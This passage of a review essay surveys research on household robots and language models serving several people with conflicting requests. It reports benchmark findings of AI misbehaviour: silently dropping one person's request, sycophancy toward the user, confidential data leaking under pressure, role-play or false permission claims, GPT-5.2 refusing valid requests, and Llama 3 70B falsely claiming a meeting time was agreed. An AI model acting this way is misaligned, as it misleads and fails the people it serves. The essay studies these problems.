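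Difficulty with ownership only partly explains these low scores. Ziliotto and colleagues suspect that the object-recognition software also contributes, because a language model can work out from the text that Linda's clothes are the green jacket in the closet, but the detector can't always find an object from such a long description. The test also never includes conflicting requests from people who share an object. "Find Roman's fireplace" and "Navigate to Brycen's fireplace" have the same answer. It would be harder if Roman wanted the fire lit and Brycen wanted it out.

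*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) presents MEMENTO, which gives a simulated robot perfect perception and motor skills to remove seeing and moving from the problem. The robot first follows complete instructions, which include facts about the person, such as which cup is their favourite. Later, it gets the same task in the same home with a vaguer instruction, such as "Place my favorite mug on the table", and has to remember which mug is meant. A similar object sits beside the right one, so a guess can easily be wrong. The right memory is always among the five that the software retrieves.

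GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 85.1% when the instruction depended on one memory, and to 63.9% when it depended on two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 94.0% to 63.7% and then 33.3%, and Llama 3.1 70B succeeded only 8.3% of the time with two memories. The models recalled the meaning of single objects fairly well but often failed on routines, such as where someone likes their toys at playtime. In one case, a person had told the robot that the toys belonged on the bench, but it put them on a table, which is sensible in general. Keeping a separate record of each user's objects and routines improved the results considerably. All these models are old, so their ranking matters less than the type of error they made, which was to follow general habits instead of a particular person's.

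MEMENTO leaves out the step of identifying the speaker, which a robot in a shared home must do before it can consult the right person's record. "My favorite mug" means one mug when Ana says it and another when Ben does.

The third benchmark comes closest to testing disagreement. Wang, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *User-Centric Object Navigation*, asked GPT-4 to write about 22,600 habits for 489 kinds of object. Software then moved objects around simulated homes to match the habits. With perfect object labels, the best method found the target in 25.1% of episodes when it received no habits, 27.8% when it received all of the household's habits, and 30.6% when a search module first picked out the relevant ones.

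The habits in UcON can contradict each other, and may come from several people. One habit might place the coffee beans by the kettle, and another on the breakfast table. The robot looks in likely places until it finds them, which works because the beans are in only one place. If Ana and Ben asked the robot to put the beans away, it would have to decide where they belong, which it couldn't find out by searching.

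So the benchmarks cover owning, remembering and looking for things, while their designers mostly leave out people who want incompatible things done with the same object. (RobotValues, from 2026, deals with competing values more directly.)

### Commands with other talk mixed in

A household robot may hear other speech besides its command. Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, tested how this affects vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written command directly into robot movements. They ran five models in simulation, adding remarks before or after the command. The models received text, so the tests did not involve speech recognition.

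Some remarks were random, such as a comment on the gloomy weather, and were 3 to 5 or 7 to 10 words long. Others mentioned where some other object was ("There's an apple on the TV stand"), described an object, or gave an order that the robot couldn't carry out ("Bake a pie with peach slices"). The table shows success rates in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Command alone | Random, 3–5 words | Random, 7–10 words | Where another object is | Impossible order |
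|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLARP | 98.3 | 90.8 | 60.7 | 46.2 | 57.8 |
| π0 | 91.5 | 77.9 | 44.8 | 55.6 | 59.6 |
| OpenVLA | 77.5 | 43.5 | 18.9 | 25.5 | 28.0 |
| MoDE | 95.5 | 91.8 | 80.3 | 84.3 | 85.0 |

(The rows come from different sets of tasks, so they show how far each model fell and don't rank the models against each other.)

Success fell as remarks got longer. Among short remarks, those about the robot's surroundings usually lowered it the most. In one run, the command was to find a lid and take it to the black table, and the remark was "On the sofa there's an apple". The robot drove to the sofa. It didn't find the lid there, and it wandered through the home trying to pick up a box, a strawberry, a toy aeroplane and a spoon.

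Moskalenko and colleagues also measured how similarly the language model inside two of the systems represented the remarks and the commands. The more similar they were, the more often the robot failed. When the similarity exceeded 0.75, success dropped by about 40% on average. They attribute this to similar remarks drawing the model's attention away from the words that name the target.

The tests did not include a room with several people, but there are good reasons to expect this problem to be more common there. One person giving an order can keep it short. With two or three people in a kitchen, somebody is usually talking, and if the software combines everyone's words into one text, the command will be surrounded by other sentences. People in a kitchen also tend to talk about the things in it. "The milk's on the counter", said to someone else, is the kind of remark that sent the simulated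 robot to the sofa.

One remedy is to have a language model extract the command before it reaches the robot's controller. When Moskalenko and colleagues tried this, it helped with random remarks, but remarks that resembled commands remained difficult. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a larger model might do better. Another remedy is to keep only the words of the person giving the order, which requires matching words to speakers more reliably than Abbo and colleagues did in their shared discussion.

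Both remedies have a further problem when people disagree. Suppose that Ana says "clear the table" and Ben says "my papers are on there". A filter looking for the main command would remove Ben's sentence because it is worded as a remark about where something is. The robot would then follow Ana's instruction and put Ben's papers away. To prevent that, the software has to check each remark for an objection before discarding it, but an objection can sound just like an ordinary remark about where something is.

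## 2026: Which person the language model sides with

According to one account of robots with language models, if Ana says "clear the table" and then Ben says "leave my papers", the robot will do what Ben wants because he spoke last. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving a robot the same two requests in both orders. The account rests partly on the Ghent study, where the robot usually answered the latest speaker but never had to grant or refuse a request. It also rests on tests of text models, in which moving an instruction to another place in the input can change whether the model follows it. The results are mixed on whether earlier or later instructions are favored, and in one common arrangement the model follows the earlier instruction most of the time.

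### Separating order from content

Suppose the robot leaves Ben's papers where they are. It may have done so because Ben spoke last, or because the model tends to choose the action that is easier to undo. A researcher can't tell which from a single conversation, and has to run it again with Ben speaking first and Ana last. If the robot leaves the papers again, the content of the requests decided the outcome, but if it moves them, the order did.

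In an invented test, a researcher runs 100 pairs of incompatible requests in both orders, and the later request wins 130 of the 200 runs. If order made no difference, the later request would win 100, because a request that wins on its content wins once when it comes first and once when it comes second. Let $c$ be the number of pairs that content decides, $l$ the number that always go to the last speaker, and $f$ the number that always go to the first speaker. A pair in $l$ gives the later request two wins, a pair in $c$ gives it one, and a pair in $f$ gives it none:

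$$c + l + f = 100, \qquad c + 2l = 130$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $l - f = 30$. If no pair always favours the first speaker, order decided 30 pairs and content decided 70. But other divisions produce the same total:

| Always the first speaker | Always the last speaker | Decided by content | Runs the later request wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 130 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 130 |
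| 35 | 65 | 0 | 130 |

In the bottom row, the order of speaking decides every disagreement, yet the later request wins in only 65% of the runs. A study therefore has to report the result for each pair as well as the total.

Language models also vary their answers between runs. A model that chose at random would side with the last speaker in both orders for about 25 of the 100 pairs, and with the first speaker in both orders for another 25. Running each order several times shows how much of an apparent order effect is chance. If Ana always wants the table clear and Ben always defends his papers, a preference for one name looks like a preference for one request. Swapping the names in half the runs separates the two.

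Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, balanced the order in this way to measure the pull of content. They gave models two formatting demands that contradict each other, such as an answer entirely in English and an answer entirely in French. Both demands stood in one user message, and the team averaged the results over both orders. They then calculated how far a model leans towards one demand wherever it stands:

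$$CB = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{R_1 + R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of answers that follow each demand. If a robot left the papers alone in 80 of 100 balanced runs and cleared them away in 20, the bias would be 0.6 towards leaving them. The six models, all from about 2024, had strong biases of this kind even between neutral demands, such as two different word counts. A robot in a kitchen may therefore favour some requests regardless of who makes them or when.

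### One message or several

Four features of these systems could give the last speaker an advantage: the way software combines several people's words into one input, the usual rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one, the model's tendency to agree with its user, and software that makes a new plan after every sentence.

The best evidence on how the input affects the model's choice comes from Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*. They wrote 1,080 small office and programming tasks, each with up to five conflicting instructions, such as five ways of capitalising the field names in a file. They kept the wording the same and changed only the position of each instruction and how it reached the model. They tested 14 openly available models, most of them both with and without written reasoning before the answer, for a total of 26 configurations and almost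 1.9 million scored replies.

In one experiment, Laddha and colleagues gave the model a user instruction that conflicted with a note it had supposedly saved earlier. They put the two in one message or in separate messages, and tried both orders. The percentages are shares of the replies that followed either the instruction or the note, and the ranges cover all 26 configurations.

| Where the two instructions stood | The earlier one won |
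|---|---|
| Both in one message | 72% to 95% |
| Each in its own message | 23% to 63% |

When the instructions came in separate messages, the models followed the later one most of the time in 16 of the 26 configurations. Qwen 3 models followed the earlier of two messages only 25% to 48% of the time, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models split almost evenly between the two.

So flattening by itself would be expected to favour the first speaker. If the software writes "Ana: clear the table; Ben: leave my papers" into one message, these results suggest that the models would usually side with Ana. If it sends each request as a new message when it is spoken, several of the same models would usually side with Ben. A programmer may choose between the two formats for convenience, and neither Ana nor Ben would know that the choice could decide whose request the robot follows.

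They probably wouldn't hear about the conflict either. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for phrases that mention a contradiction or hedge about it, and found them in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions. A robot that behaved like this would clear the table without telling Ben that it had dropped his request.

### When a later instruction should win

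If Ana says "clear the table" and a minute later "no, leave it", the robot should leave it. People expect a later instruction from the same person to replace an earlier one, and developers sometimes write the rule down. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that ranks instructions by number and tells the model to follow the later one if two with the same rank conflict. This shows what developers regard as sensible, but not what models do by default, because the conflicting instructions in the test always had different ranks and the tie rule never applied.

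The rule fails when two people share a slot. Ben's "leave my papers" then appears where a change of mind from Ana would, and only the name in front of it indicates that Ana still wants the table cleared.

One result from Laddha and colleagues fits this explanation. In Qwen 3, the later of two instructions won 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both came before the task than when the task came first or between them. They suggest that a model may read an instruction that follows the task as a correction to it. A spoken objection usually follows the task, since Ben has no reason to defend his papers until Ana has asked for a clear table. But the replacement rule can't be the full explanation, because the earlier instruction wins so often within a single message.

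A direct test would take little work. A researcher could give a model the same two sentences twice, first with both attributed to Ana, then with one attributed to Ana and the other to Ben. If the model followed the later sentence equally often in both cases, it would be treating two people as one person who had changed her mind. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

### Taking the user's side

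Sycophancy between two parties means that a model gives more weight to the interests of the person it is talking to than to those of the other side. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model with balanced sets of scenarios and found that the models were largely biased towards the user.

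In that kind of dispute, only one party is in the conversation, whereas Ana and Ben are both talking to the robot, so it isn't obvious which of them the model would treat as the user. If it treats whoever has just spoken as the user, sycophancy would produce a last-speaker effect. If it treats the person who set the robot up, or the one who talks to it most, as the user, sycophancy would favour that person in every argument, whether they spoke first or last. Testing both speaking orders could distinguish these possibilities.

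Telling the model to be fair may not help. Christian and Mazor tested this most fully for race and gender, using 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. In the typical case, adding the person's race and gender to the question multiplied or divided the odds of a "yes" by about 4 for the Qwen model and about 47 for GPT-4.1. When the models were given these details and asked to estimate what they would have decided without them, their answers were several times further from the ones they gave when they really didn't know.

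Sending the question to a fresh copy of the same model, without the biasing details, worked much better. When the original model could see the copy's answer, it usually adopted that answer and was far less sycophantic, but in a minority of cases it overrode the copy in the user's favour.

Software could do something similar for Ana and Ben by asking a fresh copy of the model what to do when one person wants a table cleared and another wants their own papers left on it. This removes the names, but one request still has to come first in the text, so the software would have to ask twice, once in each order. If the two answers differed, the model would have no stable view, and the robot should ask Ana and Ben. None of the studies here tried this suggestion.

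### Planning again after every sentence

Robot software may call the language model again whenever someone speaks. After Ana's request, the model returns a plan to clear the table. When Ben speaks, the software calls the model again with his words as the newest text, and the model may return a plan that leaves the papers alone. If Ana then says "I did ask first", her words become the newest text and the plan may change back. If the model tends strongly enough to follow the newest request, the outcome depends on who speaks last.

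There is some evidence that the timing of the question matters. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* compares asking a model for its judgement while the evidence is still coming in with asking only at the end. Timing affected many models differently from people. The effects of position were also stronger in newer models than in their predecessors, so a newer model cannot be relied on to remove them. The paper concerns judgements about evidence, though, not plans that a robot has already begun to carry out.

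Later speakers may also win because they have heard from the others. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) had AI agents plan a trip together in 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict, and repeated every meeting three times so that each agent spoke in each position. Speaking order made no significant difference when the agents wanted compatible things. When their wishes conflicted wholly or partly, proposals from the second and third speakers succeeded significantly more often than proposals from the first. The paper suggests that the later speakers could use the reactions to earlier proposals to write an itinerary that suited more of the group. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after that agent had asked the others for input.

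People also adapt their requests to what others have said. After hearing Ana, Ben might say "clear everything except the papers", which is a better request than "leave my papers" and should be followed more often. In an experiment where people speak freely, this would appear as an advantage for the last speaker. To measure the effect of order alone, researchers have to fix the wording and swap the order of the requests.

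### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues released the benchmark Muses-Bench to test how text models serve several people with different wishes and different authority. The full version of their formula adds constraints to the simplified one given earlier:

$$a^{*} = \underset{a \,\in\, \mathcal{F}(C^{\text{share}},\, \Pi)}{\arg\max}\ \big[\, w_1 U_1(a; C_1, p_1) + \dots + w_N U_N(a; C_N, p_N) \,\big]$$

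Here $a^{*}$ is the best permitted action for $N$ people. The weights $w_i$ and the measures $U_i$ mean the same as before, but $U_i$ now also depends on $C_i$, what person $i$ has kept private, and on $p_i$, that person's authority. The information open to everyone, $C^{\text{share}}$, and an explicit policy, $\Pi$, together determine $\mathcal{F}$, the set of permitted actions.

The policy rules out actions through two constraints. The precedence constraint forbids the system from granting a request at the expense of a conflicting one from somebody with more authority. The access constraint allows it to reveal private information only to people whom the policy authorises. Both constraints apply before any weighing. If the policy gives Ben the final say over his papers, moving them is excluded from $\mathcal{F}$, however much weight there is on Ana's side.

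Yang and colleagues fixed the weights and the policy in advance for each of three scenarios.

In the instruction scenario, the language model should side with the person who has more authority. For example, a chief executive might tell the system to halt work on a new model and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue the work and post updates on a personal blog. The scenario has two tests, both with 2 to 10 people. In the 304 selection cases, the language model lists which requests it accepts and refuses. In the 1,298 execution cases, it must carry out the requests under conditions that a program can check, such as a limit of 100 words.

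The score for selection is $F_1$, which falls both when the model accepts a request it should refuse and when it refuses one it should accept:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}$$

$A$ is the set of requests the model accepted, and $V$ is the set it should have accepted. If five requests are valid and the model accepts four, three of which are valid, the score is $2 \times 3 / (4 + 5)$, or 67%.

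In the access scenario, the model guards confidential information, such as salary data, and has a list of who may see it. The 216 cases include attempts to get round the list with pressure, role-play or false claims of permission. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who learn nothing they shouldn't, and the utility score is the share of authorised people who get what they asked for.

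In the meeting scenario, the model looks for a time that suits all the required attendees, who count equally. In half of the scenario's 216 cases, people state all their constraints at the start, and in the other half the model has to ask.

Yang and colleagues ran 26 models. All the scores are percentages, and the last column is the average of the other five.

| Model | Selection ($F_1$) | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
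|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
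| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.1 | 83.9 | 88.7 | 90.6 | 52.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 | 98.6 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 | 78.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.4 | 80.3 | 89.4 | 89.0 | 47.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.2 | 66.9 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 47.5 | 74.0 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 68.2 | 88.4 | 99.6 | 60.1 | 49.0 | 73.1 |
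| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 95.9 | 57.9 | 64.4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59.1 | 54.6 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 58.9 | 71.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 83.2 | 61.0 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 36.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 70.1 | 92.3 | 61.1 | 41.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.8 | 57.9 | 91.3 | 78.4 | 42.1 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 90.1 | 48.5 | 70.0 |
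| GPT-5 Nano | 84.3 | 68.2 | 87.4 | 54.9 | 48.9 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5 | 57.9 | 96.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 | 57.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.0 | 52.5 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 32.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

The five newest models in the table, GLM-5.3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hold five of the first six places, but they still have serious weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gave confidential information to the wrong person, but it failed to give it to four in ten authorised people. Even GLM-5.3 failed to arrange one in five meetings.

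A newer model from the same company isn't always better at deciding whose requests to accept. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 on selection and GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, mainly because GPT-5.2 accepted too few requests. It accepted only 46% of those it could have carried out together. In a home, a robot like this would turn down Ana's harmless request because Ben had made a different one.

### How much of the difficulty is the conflict

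Nearly all models had lower execution scores when people's instructions conflicted than when they agreed. GLM-5.3's score fell from 94.2 to 91.2, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94.2 to 86.8, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from about 86 to 62. Yang and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably respect authority when requests conflict.

The paper's control experiment weakens this conclusion for the stronger models. It gave four models a single person's request from the same scenarios, with everyone else removed. In the conflict scenarios, that person was someone with the highest authority, whose request should win even when the others are present.

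| Model | Several people, agreeing | Several people, in conflict | One person, from the agreeing cases | One person, from the conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 73.6 | 87.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3 | 49.7 | 61.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.2 |

With several people present, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 17 points lower on the conflicting cases than on the agreeing ones. With only one person present, and so no conflict, it still scored 21 points lower. GPT-5.2 shows nearly the same pattern, so the instructions in the conflicting cases were probably harder to carry out. For GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B, most or all of the drop disappears when the other people are removed, so for them the conflict itself was the problem.

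The meeting scenario gives clearer evidence that several people are harder to serve than one. The success of the same four models rose by 15 to 32 points when a single organiser answered from everybody's calendars, with identical constraints. In one failed case, a required participant told Llama 3 70B that 10:30 on Wednesday was impossible because of system maintenance. The model wrote that everyone had agreed on that time and that it had taken the maintenance into account.

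### Confidential information over several turns

In the access scenario, privacy usually weakened as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Yang and colleagues also compared the first and final replies within the same conversations for five models:

| Model | Privacy, first reply | Privacy, final reply | Utility, first reply | Utility, final reply |
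|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.9 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.1 | 96.7 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4 | 92.6 | 85.5 | 89.7 |

Utility rose for all five, while privacy fell for four of them. They seem to become more likely to hand things over to anyone who keeps asking, authorised or not. A check at the start of a conversation is therefore a poor way to predict how they will behave by the end.

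The presence of authorised people worsened privacy with one model and improved it with another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20 points when authorised people were also in the conversation, and by 7 when it was alone with the person trying to get round the rules. GPT-5.2 leaked something in 32% of the conversations it had alone with that person, and in none when authorised people were there. Yang and colleagues think the authorised people's legitimate requests may have reminded the model of the policy.

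### Two remedies and their limits

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies in the instruction scenario. The first put a register of everyone's identity, role and authority into the prompt, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. It raised the execution score of Qwen3-30B by 7.3 points and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 5.8. The changes for GPT-5.2 (up 3.4) and GPT-4o mini (down 4.0) could be due to chance.

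The second remedy was to delete the requests of everyone with less authority before the model saw them. That raised GPT-4o mini's score by 15.3 points, while Qwen3-30B's fell by 5.2, which could again be chance. Deleting a request can also remove information that the model needs for the remaining one. This works only as a diagnostic tool, because the software must know in advance whose request should win. In a home, it would remove Ben's objection before anyone had considered it.

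In another variation, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title, often an intern, and told the model that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did just as well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on the titles. The same situation arises in families when a child owns the toy on the table, since the child is junior but has authority over the toy.

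Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark's limits. Its people and their messages are synthetic, and another language model plays the people in the access and meeting scenarios. When a weaker model played them, meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points, so the absolute figures are not very informative. Human raters checked 60 sampled cases and found most plausible. The control experiments cover only four models.

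Two other limits matter more for Ana and Ben. Muses-Bench tests whether a model obeys a policy that somebody has stated, and leaves the harder task of weighing people's wishes without a stated policy to later work. It also reports no test of speaking order. In its execution test, the model receives all the requests together, and Laddha and colleagues found that in this arrangement a model usually follows the earlier instruction.

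### Telling the model whose request counts

A family could state its own policy, for example that Ben decides about his papers and Ana about everything else in the kitchen. Several studies have measured how well models follow such rankings.

The most familiar ranking puts the developer's system message above the user's. Geng and colleagues tested it with contradictory formatting demands. The models obeyed a single demand 75% to 91% of the time, but when the system message and the user made conflicting demands, they obeyed the higher-ranking one in only 10% to 46% of cases on average. Cues such as authority, expertise or general agreement influenced the models more than whether a demand came from the system message or the user. A robot might therefore give more weight to a claim that a doctor said something than to its designers' rule, even if the claim is false.

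Laddha and colleagues obtained similar results with much newer models. When an instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later one, the 24 Qwen configurations followed the earlier instruction only 6% to 42% of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank the system message highest, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. In tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, the same instruction was less effective in the system message than as labelled text in a user message, in every configuration. Those tasks resemble a robot's work more than formatting does. But the chat formats also put the tool descriptions into the system slot, so the slot itself may not be the cause.

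Moving the instruction to the end made Qwen 3 follow it 20 to 48 percentage points more often, although the model still followed it in a majority of cases in only 3 of 10 configurations. A robot's designers could try repeating the house rules after the latest remark, but speaking last would also help anyone who wanted to override those rules.

Zhang and colleagues tested rankings with up to 12 levels in 853 programming and instruction tasks. A model passed a task only if it obeyed every instruction that should win, and in the programming tasks its code also had to work. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7%, GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. Pass rates fell as levels and conflicts increased, by 7 to 24 points between the easiest and the hardest programming sets. Written reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 15.5% without it to 60.9% with the most. Changing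 the notation from "privilege 1" as the highest rank to scores where the larger number wins lowered the pass rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 8 points each in the programming tasks.

A household needs two or three levels of priority, and models do better with that few. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored more than 99% on tests with two levels. Laddha and colleagues tagged instructions with priority numbers. When their largest Qwen model reasoned in writing, it followed the stated order in 95% of the replies that obeyed one of the instructions, compared with 76% when it didn't. But when all usable replies are counted, none of their 26 configurations followed the order of two levels 95% of the time. Even at 95%, a robot would ignore the family's rule in one of every 20 arguments, which is too often for people to keep relying on it.

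### Long arguments, repetition and majorities

The person who talks most may also have an advantage. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five AI agents advise a sixth, which then answers a question with a known correct answer. One adviser argues for a wrong answer, in anywhere from one sentence to three paragraphs. The team shuffled the order of the advice, so position can't explain the results.

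On questions about social stereotypes, the longer argument lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen2.5 model by 3 to 4 points. A model twice that size lost about 10 points when the question contained enough evidence to settle the answer, but length made little difference to it when the evidence was ambiguous. The number of wrong advisers mattered more than the length of the argument. Most models held up against one or two wrong advisers out of five but did badly once there were three. When all five were wrong, Gemma 3 12B gave the correct answer less than 10% of the time.

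These are older models, and the questions have right answers. When Ana explains at length why she needs the table, she may be giving reasons that ought to count. A test of speaking order should therefore give both people sentences of the same length, or it will mix up the effects of order and length.

A majority may also sway a language model partly through repetition. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) separates the effect of repetition from that of having more speakers by presenting the same wrong answer one, two, three or six times, either as one repeated line or under as many different names. It also puts the answer into a web page or a damaged log file with no speaker. If the claim in its title holds for requests too, Ben could gain as much by saying "leave my papers" three times as by getting two friends to say it with him.

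A third person also makes the outcome harder to predict. Laddha and colleagues note that two models can follow the same instruction in every two-way conflict and still follow different instructions when three conflict. Even when they knew how often each instruction had been followed in a given arrangement, they could predict which one a model followed in only 44% to 70% of replies to three- and five-way conflicts. Testing a robot on conflicts between Ana and Ben, Ben and Cleo, and Ana and Cleo would therefore not establish what it does when all three give it conflicting instructions.

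### From text models to a robot in the kitchen

Each step from these tests to a robot changes something that could affect who wins, and no study has tested them:

| In the text tests | With a robot and two people |
|---|---|
| Laddha and colleagues' instructions come from an operator, a configuration file, a user, a tool or a saved note | Both come from people who live there |
| Every name or label is correct | The software may put Ben's words under Ana's name |
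| Instructions concern formats, files and office tasks | Requests concern objects that the robot has to see and move |
| The model receives all the conflicting instructions before it answers | Ben may object when the robot has already started |
| Nobody reacts to the answer | Ana can repeat herself or take the plates away |

Crediting sentences to the wrong person could hide an order effect or create one. If the software credits both speakers' sentences to Ana, the model's input shows Ana changing her mind, and following the later sentence is the correct response to that input. A researcher who saw only the robot's behaviour would count it as siding with the last speaker.

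The first speaker could have an advantage because the robot may act before the second person speaks. If the robot is quick, Ben's papers may be in the recycling before he notices, and the robot can at best fetch them out again. How long the robot waits before it starts might then matter more than any preference in the language model. An experiment could vary both that delay and the speaking order.

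People's reactions are the hardest part to predict from text. Once Ana hears the robot agree with Ben, she will probably repeat that she wants the table clear, which makes her the last speaker. If the robot strongly favors the last speaker, it will then agree with her, and both people will learn to keep talking to get their way. A test with one sentence from each person can't detect this.

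## 2026: Robots that push a group towards agreement

A robot that cannot choose between Ana and Ben can try to get them to agree. If they do, it doesn't have to weight their interests, and neither of them has to keep repeating a request. *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction* (Spitale, Nigro and Cross, 2026) studied two robots that worked this way, both controlled by a single language model.

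### Dividing up a shared flat

Sixty-six university students took part in 24 groups, 18 of three people and 6 of two. Each group sat at a table with a Furhat and a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The students had to agree on who would take which room in a shared flat and what each would pay, with a total budget of 2,000 Swiss francs (CHF). They had 30 turns, or about 15 minutes, and a group with no decision by then counted as not having agreed. Although this was a game, the players' wishes conflicted, because lowering one person's rent meant raising someone else's.

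The language model acted as an orchestrator, deciding at each turn whether a robot should speak, which robot, to whom, and in what words. It also wrote a short explanation of each decision. For each turn, the software logged the conversation so far, the choice to speak or stay silent, the explanation, and the robots' roles.

Each robot was either a mover, which encouraged the group to move towards agreement, or an opposer, which challenged proposals and suggested alternatives. If Ana offers 800 francs for the large room, a mover might ask whether the others can accept that, while an opposer might ask why the best room should cost so little. Some groups had two movers and the others had a mover and an opposer, and the team varied which robot played which role.

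### Reasons for speaking and for staying silent

The logs contain 610 decisions. One researcher sorted the explanations into 22 types, which the team combined into five themes. A second researcher checked a fifth of the explanations, with good agreement (kappa = 0.75).

| Theme of the explanation | Two movers | Mover and opposer | All | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing agreement | 95 | 107 | 202 | Propose a final solution and wrap up (106) |
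| Participation balancing | 84 | 83 | 167 | Wait for people to finish their thoughts (91) |
| Highlighting negotiation goals | 60 | 92 | 152 | Start a discussion or question an opinion (55) |
| Maintaining interaction | 38 | 21 | 59 | Echo or summarise (26) |
| Understanding the state of the conversation | 14 | 16 | 30 | Open the discussion (22) |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 18 and 13 for the last theme, but only 14 and 16 fit the totals.)

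The orchestrator had a robot speak in 226 of 291 decisions (78%) with two movers and in 241 of 319 (76%) with a mover and an opposer. The robots made about 19 remarks per group, more than one a minute. "Propose a final solution and wrap up" was the most common type of explanation overall, appearing more than four times per group on average.

Giving one robot the opposer's role made no significant difference to the themes or to how often the robots spoke. Spitale and colleagues think this is because the orchestrator preferred the mover even when an opposer was available. The next table covers only the groups with one mover and one opposer. Its last row and last column were calculated by subtraction from the published counts.

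| Theme | Mover spoke | Opposer spoke | Neither spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing agreement | 85 | 9 | 13 |
| Participation balancing | 18 | 11 | 54 |
| Highlighting negotiation goals | 29 | 58 | 5 |
| Maintaining interaction | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Understanding the state of the conversation | 10 | 1 | 5 |

In 54 of the 83 cases of "participation balancing", a robot stayed silent, mostly so that somebody could finish speaking. Of the 241 remarks the robots made in these groups, 94 had explanations about reaching agreement and only 29 about participation. The opposer spoke mainly about the goals of the negotiation, such as fair prices. It responded to what someone had said in 57 of its 83 remarks, a larger share than the mover's 88 of 158.

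The difference between the roles is large, and the paper reports it as statistically significant. However, the 241 remarks come from only some of the 24 conversations, and remarks within one conversation probably resemble each other, so they are weaker evidence than 241 independent remarks would be.

The team asked for this emphasis on agreement, since the task was to agree and the mover's role was to help the group do so. The study therefore doesn't show that a language model without these instructions would push people towards agreement. The 44 explanations about fair prices are more surprising, because fairness doesn't appear in the paper's description of either role. Spitale and colleagues suggest that fairness worked as an unstated norm, and they worry about how such values might subtly influence a group.

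### Why the explanations don't show how the model decided

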